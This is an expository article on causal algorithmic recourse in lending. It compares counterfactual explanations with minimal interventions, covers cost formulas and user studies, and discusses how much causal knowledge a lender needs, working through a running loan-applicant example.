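| 0.9 | 5 | 0.55 (refuse) |
| 1 | no rise is enough | 0.50 (refuse) |

Someone who spends half of any extra income needs twice the rise that the simple calculation gives, and someone who spends 90% needs ten times as much. If α is 1, spending goes up by as much as income and the difference between them never changes. If α is above 1, earning more reduces the difference, so in the model a pay cut would secure the loan. No lender should recommend a pay cut, which is a reason to distrust the straight-line equation at such values.

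Advice that asks for too little change is probably worse than advice that asks for too much. The applicant who earns $25,000 more does unnecessary work but gets the loan, while the person who earns 0.5 more in this example follows the advice in full and is refused again.

### Why the minimal intervention costs no more

By Proposition 4.1, the minimal intervention costs no more than an action taken from a nearest counterfactual explanation, provided that the person can carry out that action and it changes the decision.

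The lowest-cost action found by the causal search can't cost more than the action taken from the counterfactual, because the search covers every feasible action that works, including that one. This would hold for any cost formula and any causal model, even a badly wrong one, because "works" means only that the action works according to the model. The result is therefore not evidence that causal advice saves people effort in practice.

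The paper's stated condition is also too weak. It requires only that the lender's model would accept the counterfactual profile, but the action belongs to the set only if the model would accept the profile that the action leads to. In the income example with α at 0.5, the lender would accept an income of 1.5 and an expenditure of 0.5, so the stated condition holds. The action derived from that profile is a rise of 0.5, but the minimal intervention is a larger rise of 1.

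The proposition is correct if "achieves recourse" means that the action would change the decision after its side effects. The comparison then excludes the rise of 0.5, which would not change the decision. This small repair to the proof leaves the practical argument intact, since advice that is easier to follow is no better if it doesn't work.

### What an intervention can represent

The interventions so far have been *hard* interventions, which cut a feature off from its causes. They describe a randomised trial well, since experimenters decide who receives aspirin regardless of age or any other patient characteristic. When people follow advice, however, the old causes often continue to operate. Karimi and colleagues therefore also allow *additive* interventions, which keep a feature's equation and add the chosen change to the result.

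The choice between a hard and an additive intervention can change the lender's decision. Suppose the loan applicant gets a $5,000 raise and $2,500 from relatives. As a hard intervention, the gift sets the balance to $27,500, and the applicant saves none of the raise. The lender's total is $80,000 plus $137,500, or $217,500, and the lender refuses. With an additive intervention, the applicant also saves $1,500 of the raise, so the balance is $29,000 and the total is exactly $225,000. The additive version is more realistic, and Karimi and colleagues note that it would be unwise to recommend giving up a habit of saving.

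Sometimes people can choose whether to make a hard intervention. For example, a team can decide whether to build a greenhouse, which is a hard intervention because it stops temperature from depending on altitude. In other cases only one kind of intervention is possible. An insulin injection adds to what a diabetic patient's body already regulates and can't switch that regulation off, while an amputation is a hard intervention. A structural causal model doesn't determine which kind is right, so somebody who knows what each feature means has to decide before the search begins.

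A hard intervention can still be worded as a change. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* prescribes an amount to add to the person's current value, such as $5,000 more in the bank, rather than a fixed target such as $30,000. With a fixed target for every feature, the predicted result would be the same whatever the person's starting data, so errors in those data would appear not to matter.

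*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses additive interventions in a linear model, where a matrix converts any action into its total effect on every feature. For the loan applicant, the matrix would convert a $1 raise into $1 of salary and $0.30 of savings, which the lender's rule counts as $2.50. The method recommends the action with the best score after subtracting a penalty that grows with the square of each change.

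If a dollar of salary and a dollar in the bank were equally hard to gain, the formula would recommend $2 of direct saving for every $1 of raise. If the causal model had no arrow from salary to savings, it would recommend $5 for every $1. So the causal model can change the balance between two recommended actions as well as their size.

A harder problem is that one action may change several features at once. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) describes an applicant who follows advice to increase their income by changing jobs. This resets their years of employment to zero, and the model rejects them again. The change of job affects both features. An arrow from income to years of employment would misrepresent this, because a raise from the same employer leaves years of employment unchanged.

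Moving a rice paddy changes its altitude, sunlight and rainfall together, just as changing jobs can change several features at once. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume each real action intervenes on only one variable, and they leave actions with several direct effects to later work. Until a model includes such actions, it can still give bad advice about changing jobs, even if its causal graph correctly describes how features affect one another.

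### Features that change only as a consequence

Earlier methods tended to treat "cannot be changed directly" and "cannot change" as the same thing. This is reasonable when features are independent, since each one can then change only through direct action. Once features affect one another, Karimi and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

| Kind of feature | Example | What the search may do |
|---|---|---|
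| Immutable | race | neither set it nor set anything that affects it |
| Mutable but not actionable | credit score | let it change as a result of other actions |
| Actionable | bank balance | set it directly or let it change |

The distinction between mutable and actionable features corrects the false proof that the applicant has no recourse in the loan example, where the auditor had marked the balance as something the applicant couldn't change directly. Once the balance counts as mutable but not actionable, it can rise with salary, and the search finds that a $10,000 raise is enough.

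If a feature such as race is immutable, the search must also leave alone every feature with an arrow leading to it, because the causal model would otherwise predict that intervening on those features changes the immutable one. Karimi and colleagues give birthplace as an example, which assumes that the graph has an arrow from birthplace to race.

Even an actionable feature may be changeable only under certain conditions. Ustun and colleagues allowed conditions on a feature's own starting value, such as the rule that nobody can lose a doctorate. Karimi and colleagues add conditions on the values of other features before or after the action. For example, a person on a temporary visa can't apply for credit, and a patient may be able to have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control. The search can enforce these conditions, but it doesn't plan a sequence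 of steps, which Karimi and colleagues also leave to later work.

### Earlier attempts to include causes

In 2019, two groups had already tried to use causal models for recourse. Karimi and colleagues reject both methods because the methods still search for profiles rather than interventions, even though causal knowledge influences which profiles they find.

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, first train a model that compresses each client's record into a few hidden numbers and can turn such numbers back into a realistic record. Their method, REVISE, starts from the client's own hidden numbers and adjusts them step by step until the classifier accepts the corresponding record. The resulting record tends to stay close to the data but can contradict itself. Joshi and colleagues point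 out one such contradiction, in which the client's most recent bill is about 2,060 but the highest bill over six months is about 1,549.

A version of REVISE applies to decisions about treatment. Here the hidden numbers stand for unrecorded factors that affect both the treatment and its outcome, such as wealth when a drug is expensive. The method assumes a given treatment, then changes the estimated hidden factors to find a small change in the patient's record that would lead to a better outcome. A structural counterfactual instead keeps the background variables fixed, because they describe the particular person who is going to act. The record that REVISE finds may describe a patient who responds well to the drug, but the original patient can't learn from it how to become like that.

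Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, change the measure of distance instead. For a feature without causes in the graph, they compare the new value with the person's original value, as usual. For a feature with causes, they compare it with the value that the structural equation predicts from the new values of those causes. This penalizes a profile with a higher degree but the same age, because getting a degree takes time.

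The measure reduced the number of impossible profiles in their experiments, which compared their methods with one that relies on the distribution of the data. On records used to predict high incomes, only about 40% of that method's profiles satisfied the constraints on age and education, and their own methods did better. For a 41-year-old man with some college education, the distribution-based method produced a profile with a master's degree at 41, while theirs produced one with a master's degree at 46. But all six profiles they list for this man from their own methods also changed his race to white and his marital status to married, so nobody could follow them as advice, even though the methods enforced the constraint on education and age.

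Karimi and colleagues object that the penalty discourages direct action on any feature that has causes, since such action moves the feature away from its predicted value. The search therefore tends to change features without causes, which are often traits like birthplace, age and gender. They also object that the method has no explicit abduction step, so it is unclear how it accounts for individual differences.

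The loan example shows why abduction matters. The equation predicts savings of 30% of salary, but this applicant has $2,500 more than that. If the penalty is strong enough to keep the balance at its predicted value, the nearest acceptable profile has a salary of $90,000 and a balance of $27,000. This calculation omits the extra $2,500, so it calls for a $15,000 raise when $10,000 would be enough.

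In an appendix, Mahajan and colleagues replied to the preprint by Karimi and colleagues. Their example is a loan model in which income affects house rent, and rent affects savings. A hard intervention could set the rent above the person's income, which no one could sustain. They therefore let the causes of a changed feature continue to affect it. Where people can change a feature independently, they suggest treating it as having no causes.

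Later work on counterfactuals supports each side on a different question. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) argues that only the feature being changed should be cut off from its causes. It adds that a method that keeps this link seems to remain at the level of association, the lowest level in Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops the alternative, which keeps all the causal laws and allows the background variables to change. On this reading, a balance of $30,000 would have to be explained by an earlier difference, such as a salary of about $91,700 or a more frugal year.

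Backtracking is a sensible way to explain how someone might have come to have $30,000. But an applicant who wants advice needs to know what will happen after depositing another $5,000, which doesn't change their past salary. Hard interventions can produce impossible rents, as the rent example shows, but the minimal-intervention problem allows conditions such as requiring rent to stay below income. Adding that condition would remove the danger without giving up interventions.

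### The test on German loan records

Karimi and colleagues also compared the two kinds of advice using some features from a German credit dataset. In their graph, gender and age affect the amount of credit, and the amount affects the repayment period. They treated gender as immutable, age as something that can only increase, the amount as actionable, and the period as mutable but not actionable. A separate model predicted whether each customer was a bad risk.

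One customer was a 32-year-old man with $1,938 of credit over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual explanation changed only his age, so the advice was to wait six years. The minimal intervention was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the paper's measure of effort, the intervention required 42% less.

They then repeated the comparison for 50 people whom the model had classified unfavourably. On average, following the counterfactual explanations took 39% more effort (±24) than following the causal advice when the lender's model was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. It took 65% more (±8) when the model was a decision tree. For the 32-year-old, waiting six years took over 70% more effort than the causal advice, so their example favoured their method more than either average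 did.

Proposition 4.1 already implies that the minimal intervention's cost can't exceed that of rival advice that works, as long as both are evaluated with the same causal model. Only the size of the difference is new. Karimi and colleagues compared costs but did not report how many people would have followed the rival advice and been refused again, which is a more serious failure than excess cost.

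The size of the difference depends on a causal model that nobody tested. The researchers drew the graph themselves and fitted its equations by linear regression, predicting each feature from its assumed causes. A regression can show that larger loans tend to have longer repayment periods, but not that borrowing less would shorten the period. Perhaps people who buy a car borrow more and take longer to repay than people who buy a washing machine. If the purpose of the loan explains the pattern, someone who borrows $800 less for the same car might still take 24 months to repay. No borrower carried out either kind of advice.

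The widely used version of the data contains severe coding errors, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and the amounts are Deutsche Marks transformed by an unknown formula, so the "$800" is not an actual amount by which anyone could reduce a loan. Sex is also unrecoverable, because single men share a code with women who were not single. This matters less for the calculation here, where gender stays constant and cancels out, than for the comparison by Ustun and colleagues, who reported different recourse costs for men and women from German loan records.

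The advice to the 32-year-old depends heavily on the cost formula. In mlr-org's *German Credit Dataset (Preprocessed)*, a subset of the same records, ages run from 19 to 75 and amounts from 276 to 18,424. Dividing each change by its range gives waiting six years a cost of 6/56, or 0.107. Waiting one year and borrowing 800 less costs 1/56 + 800/18,148, or 0.062, which reproduces the 42% reduction in cost. The same formula treats borrowing 800 less as equal to waiting about two and a half years, a trade-off that isn't based on the borrower's own preferences.

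## What a person can do, and at what cost

The advice to the 32-year-old borrower depended on a formula that equated borrowing 800 less with waiting about two and a half years. Causal recourse and nearest counterfactual explanations both use such a formula to minimise effort, and both assume that the features in a lender's file correspond to things a person can do. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) questioned both the formula and this assumption in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. The paper discusses counterfactual explanations and the "principal reasons" that American lenders must give after a refusal. It appeared two months before the preprint by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, but most of its objections also apply to causal recourse.

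### Four hidden assumptions

One assumption behind counterfactual explanations is that a change in a feature maps clearly to an action. An applicant who needs a higher income could look for a better-paid job, ask for a raise or work more hours, and each action affects other features differently. Suppose a lender adds income in thousands of dollars to twice the number of years in the current job, and approves loans at a total of 60. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and three years in the job has a total of 56, so an income of $54,000 would have been enough. But if the applicant changes employer to get $54,000, the years reset to zero and the total falls to 54. Staying another year and getting a $2,000 raise brings it to 60. The numbers are invented, but Barocas and colleagues describe the same two cases.

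Causal recourse only partly solves this problem, because Karimi and colleagues assume that each action directly changes only one feature. A modeller could add "change employer" to the causal graph as a variable with arrows to both features, but someone would first have to think of that action, which may not appear in the lender's records, and estimate its effects. Neither kind of search accounts for timing unless the designer builds it into the cost or the constraints. If six more months in the job would secure the loan, it makes no sense to spend them on gruelling work to earn a raise, but someone who needs credit now may still prefer the better-paid job.

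Another assumption is that the lender's data can put changes in different features on one scale. Barocas and colleagues imagine two competing lenders. In one lender's data, $5,000 of income is equivalent to a year in the job, while in the other's, $10,000 is. The two lenders may give the same person different advice, although each change would take that person the same effort in either case. Causal recourse has the same problem, because a causal model predicts an action's effects but not its difficulty.

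People also have aims outside the model, which are easy to overlook. An explanation might recommend more years in the current job to someone who is about to leave it for better health insurance. A higher income is useful for much more than getting a loan, so an applicant might sensibly prefer a raise even if the cost function assigns it a higher cost than other changes. Causal recourse has the same limitation unless the lender learns about these aims and includes them in the cost function.

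The remaining assumption is that the model is stable and simple enough for advice to make sense. Lenders retrain their models, sometimes because borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. A model may also favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so someone who overshoots the target loses the benefit. Loans also differ in their interest rates, and advice on how to qualify for an expensive loan may be useless to a careful borrower who would accept only a cheap one. Causal recourse as Karimi and colleagues define it has the same limits, since it also holds the model fixed and treats the decision as yes or no, but it can predict some cases of overshooting caused by side effects.

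### Three plans under five formulas

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) lists the usual cost functions as the sum of absolute changes, Euclidean distance, a percentile measure and costs learned from people's comparisons. The loan example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that applicants' salaries run from $20,000 to $140,000 and their balances from $4,000 to $44,000, so the ranges are $120,000 and $40,000. Suppose also that these values have the following percentiles:

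| Salary | Percentile | Balance | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | 80th | $25,000 | 87th |
| $80,000 | 84th | $27,500 | 91st |
| $85,000 | 88th | $30,000 | 94th |

The applicant can get the loan with a $10,000 raise, $5,000 of extra saving, or a $5,000 raise and a $2,500 gift from relatives. Each plan brings the lender's total to exactly $225,000 if the applicant keeps saving 30% of salary. The costs below include only deliberate changes, as in causal recourse, so they exclude the savings that follow from a raise.

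| Cost formula | $10,000 raise | $5,000 saved | $5,000 raise and $2,500 gift | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes in dollars | 10,000 | 5,000 | 7,500 | saving |
| Sum of changes, each divided by its range | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.104 | raise |
| Euclidean distance, each change divided by its range | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.075 | raise and gift |
| Largest percentile shift | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 | raise and gift |
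| Sum of log-percentile shifts | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.59 | raise |

If the raise and the extra saving are the only options, saving has the lower cost under two formulas and the raise under three. Euclidean distance gives each plan the same cost as the plain sum above it does, because each plan changes only one feature. The two formulas differ on the combined plan. The sum puts its cost exactly halfway between the costs of the other two, while Euclidean distance squares the changes, which gives two moderate changes a lower cost than one large one.

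The percentile formulas give different results because they treat the top of the distribution differently. Saving $5,000 moves the applicant up only seven percentiles, but past more than half of the people who had larger balances. The log-percentile formula, which Ustun and colleagues proposed for advice to individuals, assigns a high cost to overtaking them.

Dividing by the range also makes the cost sensitive to extreme values. If one person with a salary of $260,000 joins the data, the salary range doubles and the cost of the $10,000 raise halves to 0.042, even though nothing about the applicant's job has changed. The median absolute deviation, which Wachter and colleagues recommend, is much less sensitive to one extreme value, but it also describes the population rather than the applicant's effort.

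*RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing recourse methods, states that no single metric is sufficient. One of its metrics is the number of features changed, on the grounds that fewer changes are simpler to understand and carry out. The combined plan would rank last on this metric.

### What people say they would do

No published study appears to have followed real applicants after a refusal to see whether they took the advice and what happened next. The limited evidence from people concerns imagined refusals. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 review by Mark Keane and colleagues, in which only 21% of studies of counterfactual methods included user tests and 7% used such tests to compare methods.

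In two experiments on understanding by Greta Warren and colleagues, with more than 330 participants, counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions more than causal explanations or no explanation did. The causal explanations in these experiments stated why a decision was made, not what effect an action would have, so the result isn't evidence against causal recourse.

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested whether people prefer advice that involves smaller changes. They asked 362 Japanese workers interested in a car loan to imagine applying for one worth a third of their annual income. Participants submitted their own details under 16 headings, including job title, years of service and working hours. Everyone then received a refusal and five plans for getting approved, drawn from 4,057 other profiles. One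 plan had the fewest changes, one had the smallest range-normalised distance, and three were chosen at random.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable each plan was as an explanation for the refusal and how willing they would be to carry it out. The researchers discarded plans with a change the participant considered impossible, which left 1,738 evaluations. Neither the number of changes nor the distance had a detectable relationship with the reasonableness ratings. Willingness to act was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and then levelled off. So the usual formulas identified the plans people were most willing to try, but were little help in choosing between two demanding ones.

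The explanations were false, which weakens the finding about them. The imaginary lender had a hidden rule against loans of more than a quarter of the applicant's income, and the profiles omitted income. Any participant who doubted that two more hours of teleworking would secure the loan was therefore right. This problem affects the ratings of willingness less, though people may be reluctant to follow a plan they don't believe in.

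Choudhury and colleagues ran a pilot in which 20 online workers each made 20 choices between two ways of reversing a loan refusal. One option was nearer by the range-normalised sum, and the other was nearer once the researchers had weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. Participants chose the option nearer by the unweighted sum about 64% of the time, so the researchers' weights predicted their choices worse than no weights. One participant preferred moving from a private employer to a government one over borrowing less. Another ranked credit score as the second-easiest feature to change, while a third ranked it as the hardest. The 64% comes from pairs on which the two measures disagreed, so it doesn't show how well the unweighted sum would predict choices on ordinary pairs.

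### Learning each person's costs

If people differ this much, a lender could learn the costs from each applicant's own choices. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, proposed doing so with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. It gives each feature i a strength βᵢ and puts the probability that a person would rather change feature i than feature j at

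exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. A computer finds the strengths that best fit the person's answers. Each feature's weight in the cost formula is then −βᵢ, so features the person prefers to change have a lower cost.

Choudhury and colleagues tested this in two one-hour interviews with each of 41 people, recruited largely through student mailing lists, personal contacts and social media. In the first interview, participants made 25 choices, from which the researchers estimated their weights. In the second, they made 15 choices between the nearest option under their own weights and the nearest option under plain distance. They chose the personalised option 80% of the time on average. Most participants agreed with weights shared by everyone only 40–60% of the time. Rounding the recommended amounts, for example to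 an income of $5,500 instead of $5,257.29, made almost no difference.

This is good evidence that personal weights predict stated preferences, at least for this group and for loans with five features. But those preferences don't fully determine the weights that the cost formula needs. Adding the same number to every weight leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so weights of 1 and 2 fit a person's answers as well as weights of 11 and 12. In the cost formula, however, the first pair makes one feature count twice as much as the other, while the second makes them count almost equally. A further convention is needed to fix the weights, and the recommended action may depend on which one is chosen.

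Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, compared cost functions using four metrics to check whether they meet the minimal requirements for a meaningful distance. They also used large language models in place of human labellers, with instructions about what makes a change costly. Methods based on the Bradley–Terry model performed best, but only when the language models supplied additional labels. Kenny and colleagues recommend this combination in practice. It makes comparisons cheap to collect, but a language model given no information about an applicant's circumstances can at best estimate what people in general find difficult, so the participants who disagreed about credit scores would get the same costs.

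*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) also tested AI models as substitutes for people, using 200 plans for 39 refused applicants in the German credit data. For GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5 122B, the rank correlation between a plan's nearness and the model's stated willingness to follow it was 0.50, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The test compared the models with a distance formula because materials from the original human study were unavailable, so it can't show that the models judge effort as people do.

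A lender that doesn't know an applicant's costs can offer several options, but it still has to decide which ones. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) describes a method that considers many cost functions a person might have and finds the lowest-cost option in a set under each. The method searches for the set with the lowest average of these minimum costs. In the loan example, a set with both the raise and the extra saving would do well, because someone who finds one hard can choose the other.

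### Changes that are out of reach

Some changes are impossible for a particular person, and giving them a higher weight may not keep them out of the advice. In their second interviews, Choudhury and colleagues made a participant's preferred option more demanding step by step until the participant switched to the alternative or rejected both. One participant could not imagine their income rising by more than 20% unless they changed jobs. Another would not consider aiming for a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments.

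Choudhury and colleagues therefore proposed a model in which people first discard any option that exceeds one of their limits, then choose the remaining option with the lowest personal cost. The model correctly predicted 27 of the 32 choices in which both options were acceptable. They warn that they developed it from the same interviews, so it may fit other people less well.

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* adds similar limits to causal recourse. Before the search begins, applicants mark the features they can't act on. These marks are *hard constraints*, which remove actions from the search. An applicant with no money to put aside, for example, can rule out direct saving. Applicants can also rank the other features by difficulty or give each one a score, and these *soft constraints* change the costs of the remaining actions.

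The experiments used answers that a computer generated at random, not answers from real applicants. The main dataset simulated loan applicants who could in principle change their income, savings, loan amount and repayment period. One method was a grid search that used the true causal equations and accepted only plausible results, meaning profiles at least as likely in the data as the person's original one. The other was a neural network called iCARMA, which favoured plausible results but did not require them.

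| Features the person can act on | Grid search: validity | iCARMA: validity | iCARMA: plausible results | Average cost (grid search / iCARMA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.9% | 89% | 0.057 / 0.069 |
| 3 | 80% | 99.5% | 69% | 0.070 / 0.073 |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% | 0.078 / 0.090 |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% | 0.077 / 0.076 |

With only two features available, the grid search found advice for little more than half of the people. iCARMA still found advice for nearly everyone, but more than half of the resulting profiles were implausible. The average cost rose only modestly, partly because it includes only valid recommendations and so excludes people for whom the search found nothing. Recourse was bound to be harder to find with fewer available actions, but how much harder depends on which actions real applicants would rule out, and random answers can't show that.

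Soft constraints worsened the results less. When the methods ignored the applicants' rankings, the grid search recommended that 61% of people change the feature they had ranked hardest, and iCARMA did so for 85%. When the penalty for changing a feature rose steadily with its difficulty, these figures fell to 44% and 3%. The grid search's validity stayed at 96%, but the share of plausible results from iCARMA fell from 89% to 53%. Advice to change the feature someone ranks hardest is useless if they cannot change it at all, so an audit that collects only rankings will overestimate how many people have recourse.

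Asking for this information creates what Barocas and colleagues call the *autonomy paradox*. To give advice that fits a person's life, a lender may need to know about an illness, a new baby or an ageing relative, but collecting those facts invades the privacy that autonomy also requires. People tell their lawyers such things, but a lender, unlike a lawyer, has no duty to act in their interest. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* assumes that applicants will answer truthfully because a false answer would only get them unsuitable advice. That is reasonable if the lender uses the answers for nothing else, but an applicant who suspects that they will influence the next credit decision has a good reason to hide a limitation. Applicants would reveal less if the form asked which features they cannot change without asking why.

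## How much causal knowledge recourse needs

Applicants can tell a lender which changes are out of reach, but they may not know how a feasible change will affect the rest of their data. Causal recourse uses a structural causal model to predict those effects. In the loan example, we can calculate that a $10,000 raise is enough because we are given an equation for savings. A real lender has only its records of salaries and balances, so to predict the effects of a raise, it has to work out which features affect which, how strong each effect is, and whether anything unrecorded affects several features at once.

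The main objection to Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera's approach is that it assumes the true causal model is known. They raised this objection themselves four months after their preprint, in a paper with Julius von Kügelgen. They wrote that the true model is generally unknown and that advice based on a wrong one may fail.

### Unknown equations

Under the savings equation, most of the loan applicant's $25,000 balance comes from saving 30% of salary. But someone on the same $75,000 salary who saves only 10% of it and inherited $17,500 would have the same balance, and nothing in the file would distinguish the two people. After a $10,000 raise, the heir's balance would be $26,000 rather than the $28,000 the equation predicts. The lender's total would then be $215,000, and the heir would be refused again.

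More data about other people may not help. Plečko and colleagues describe two models that produce identical data. A feature X is either 0 or 1 and affects a number W, which must be at least 1 for approval. A background variable U follows a bell curve centred on zero.

| Model | W when X = 0 | W when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plus model | X + U | X + U |
| Minus model | X + U | X − U |

For a person with X = 0 and W = 0.5, abduction gives U = 0.5 in both models. If this person changes X to 1, W becomes 1.5 in the plus model and the lender approves. In the minus model, W stays at 0.5 and the lender refuses.

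The bell curve is symmetrical, so −U has the same distribution as U. Among people with X = 1, W therefore has the same average and spread in both models, and the lender's records would look the same whichever model was true. A randomised trial wouldn't distinguish the models either. If experimenters set X by tossing a coin, W would average 1 higher in the group with X = 1 under both models.

The models differ in who gains. In the plus model everyone gains 1. In the minus model a person gains 1 − 2U, so people with a low W gain a lot and people with a W above 0.5 lose. Each person in a trial has only one value of X, so the trial can't show who gains. Observing people before and after a change would help, but only to the extent that their background variables stay the same between applications.

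A complete reversal of this kind is probably rare, but milder versions seem common. If X is a training course and W is income, some people will gain more from the course than others, and the average gain doesn't show whether a particular applicant will gain enough.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues had proved the general result in 2020 with a different pair of models. If an action changes a feature that affects other features, only someone who knows the true equations can, in general, guarantee that it will work, and no amount or type of data can replace that knowledge. Even the true equations may not be enough, because a person's features are sometimes compatible with several values of a background variable that lead to different outcomes.

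Despite this result, the lender can guarantee some advice without knowing any equation. Saving another $5,000 has no effect on salary, so it will secure the loan as long as the lender's rule stays the same. The result also allows exceptions where partial causal knowledge is enough. If the lender knows only that a raise won't reduce the applicant's balance, it can still guarantee that a $25,000 raise will secure the loan. A nearest counterfactual explanation gives this same demanding advice, so the applicant's extra effort can sometimes make up for the lender's lack of causal knowledge.

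### Averaging over possible equations

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues proposed two remedies that both still require the causal graph. One replaces the single savings equation with a large family of possible equations. It assumes that each feature depends on its causes through some curve, plus normally distributed noise. A *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves, gives more weight to the curves that fit the records well. The likely curves almost coincide where there are many records and spread out where there are few.

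The method applies Pearl's three steps to the whole family. In abduction, each curve implies a different background variable for the applicant, so the result is a range of values instead of a single number. The action is the same as before. Prediction then gives a range of possible profiles, and the lender's model gives each profile a score between 0 and 1, with approval at 0.5. The search looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

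average score ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of the score

The number γ sets the safety margin. At zero, the average score only has to reach the threshold. A higher γ requires more of the applicant when the curves disagree.

The loan example shows the effect if the lender's total stands in for the score. Suppose savings rates of 20%, 30% and 40% are equally plausible. A $10,000 raise brings the total to $220,000, $225,000 or $230,000, so the average is exactly at the threshold but the lowest rate leads to a refusal. With γ at 1, the applicant needs a raise of about $11,950. With γ at 2, the applicant needs about $14,850, so a large margin can require a larger raise than planning for the worst case, since $12,500 would be enough even at the lowest rate.

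The paper's formula for the spread of outcomes wrongly adds the uncertainty about the applicant's background variable to the uncertainty about the curve at the new salary, as if the two were independent. If the estimated curve is too high at the applicant's present salary, the estimated background variable is too low, and these errors largely cancel when the salary changes only a little. The formula therefore gives some spread even to an action that changes nothing, whose outcome should be certain. This makes advice about small changes more cautious than necessary, which is safer than making it not cautious enough.

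### Averaging over similar people

The other remedy makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates how an action would turn out on average for people who resemble the applicant, in these steps:

1. Hold the features that the action can't affect at the applicant's own values.
2. Set the features that the applicant would change to their new values.
3. Draw each descendant at random from the values that people with the same causes have in the records, taking causes before effects.
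4. Repeat many times, then apply the same condition on the average score and its spread.

A neural network learns the distributions for the third step. If nothing unrecorded affects several features at once, the graph and the records are enough to determine the group's average result. In the example from Plečko and colleagues, this method would give a 50% chance that W reaches 1 after the action. That is correct for the group under both models, but it doesn't tell us what will happen to the person with W = 0.5.

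The method omits abduction, so it ignores the information in the applicant's own savings. Both it and the penalty that Mahajan and colleagues proposed recommend a raise of $15,000 instead of $10,000, even without a safety margin. Someone with the same starting salary but $18,000 in savings would need a raise of $24,000, but the method still recommends $15,000.

Plečko and colleagues warn that reasoning about groups can give the wrong answer. In their example, an action has a 50% chance of success, but a calculation for the group gives zero because it holds constant a feature that the action would change. The method by Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues would give 50%, because it holds constant only the features that the action can't affect.

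### What the simulations found

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues tested both remedies on simulated people, because checking whether advice works requires knowing the true equations. In a test with three features, advice based on fitted straight-line equations always worked when the true equations were straight lines, but only 54% of the time when they were curves. Advice based on the Gaussian process always worked in both cases.

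A larger test simulated loan applicants with seven features: age, gender, education, loan amount, repayment period, income and savings. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers wrote the equations to match relations they found intuitive. For example, savings begin to rise only after income passes a subsistence level, which a straight line can't reproduce. The costs below are Euclidean distances, with each change expressed as a percentage of the feature's range.

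| Method | Linear classifier: validity / cost | Neural network: validity / cost | Random forest: validity / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% / 15.8 | 100% / 11.0 | 100% / 15.2 |
| Fitted straight lines | 19% / 15.4 | 80% / 11.0 | 94% / 15.6 |
| Fitted curves | 41% / 15.6 | 87% / 11.1 | 92% / 15.1 |
| Gaussian process | 100% / 18.0 | 100% / 11.7 | 100% / 16.3 |
| Group average | 94% / 23.7 | 95% / 12.0 | 100% / 17.9 |

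With the linear classifier, advice based on fitted straight lines failed for four people in five. The Gaussian process fixed this with a moderate increase in cost, from 15.4 to 18.0. The group method had a considerably higher cost and still failed for 6% of people. Better estimates wouldn't have helped much, since a version that calculated the group averages from the true equations failed for 7%.

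The fitted equations were probably not as bad as the 19% suggests. Advice based on a single set of equations is meant to bring a person's score exactly to the threshold, so a small error is enough to cause a refusal. The advice from the Gaussian process included a safety margin (γ = 2.5). Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that with smaller margins, people had to change less but the advice was valid less often. They did not try adding a margin to the straight-line advice, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from averaging over equations and how much from asking people to do more.

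They also left out methods that ignore causes, because such methods don't specify whether descendants may change or the cost of holding them constant. That is a good reason not to compare costs, but they could still have compared validity by applying the non-causal advice to each person and calculating the side effects from the true equations, as they did when testing the fitted straight lines. Without that comparison, these results don't show whether a poor causal model is better than none.

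### An unknown graph

Both remedies assume that the lender knows which way every arrow points, but the lender often can't tell this from records. If salaries and balances rise together, an arrow from salary to balance may fit the data as well as an arrow from balance to salary. The lender can infer some directions from how variables are related in the records. For example, if age and education were unrelated in the whole population but both affected income, they would be related among people with the same income. Graphs that imply the same pattern of such relations form a *Markov equivalence class*. They have the same links, but some arrows differ in direction.

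Li, Sinnott and colleagues, including Karimi, apply this to recourse in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026). In their example, a mortgage applicant's savings may reduce debt, or debt may prevent saving, and it's impossible to tell which from the data. The action that takes the least effort under each graph leads to a refusal under the other. Setting both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both graphs, because the intervention removes the arrow between them, whichever way it points.

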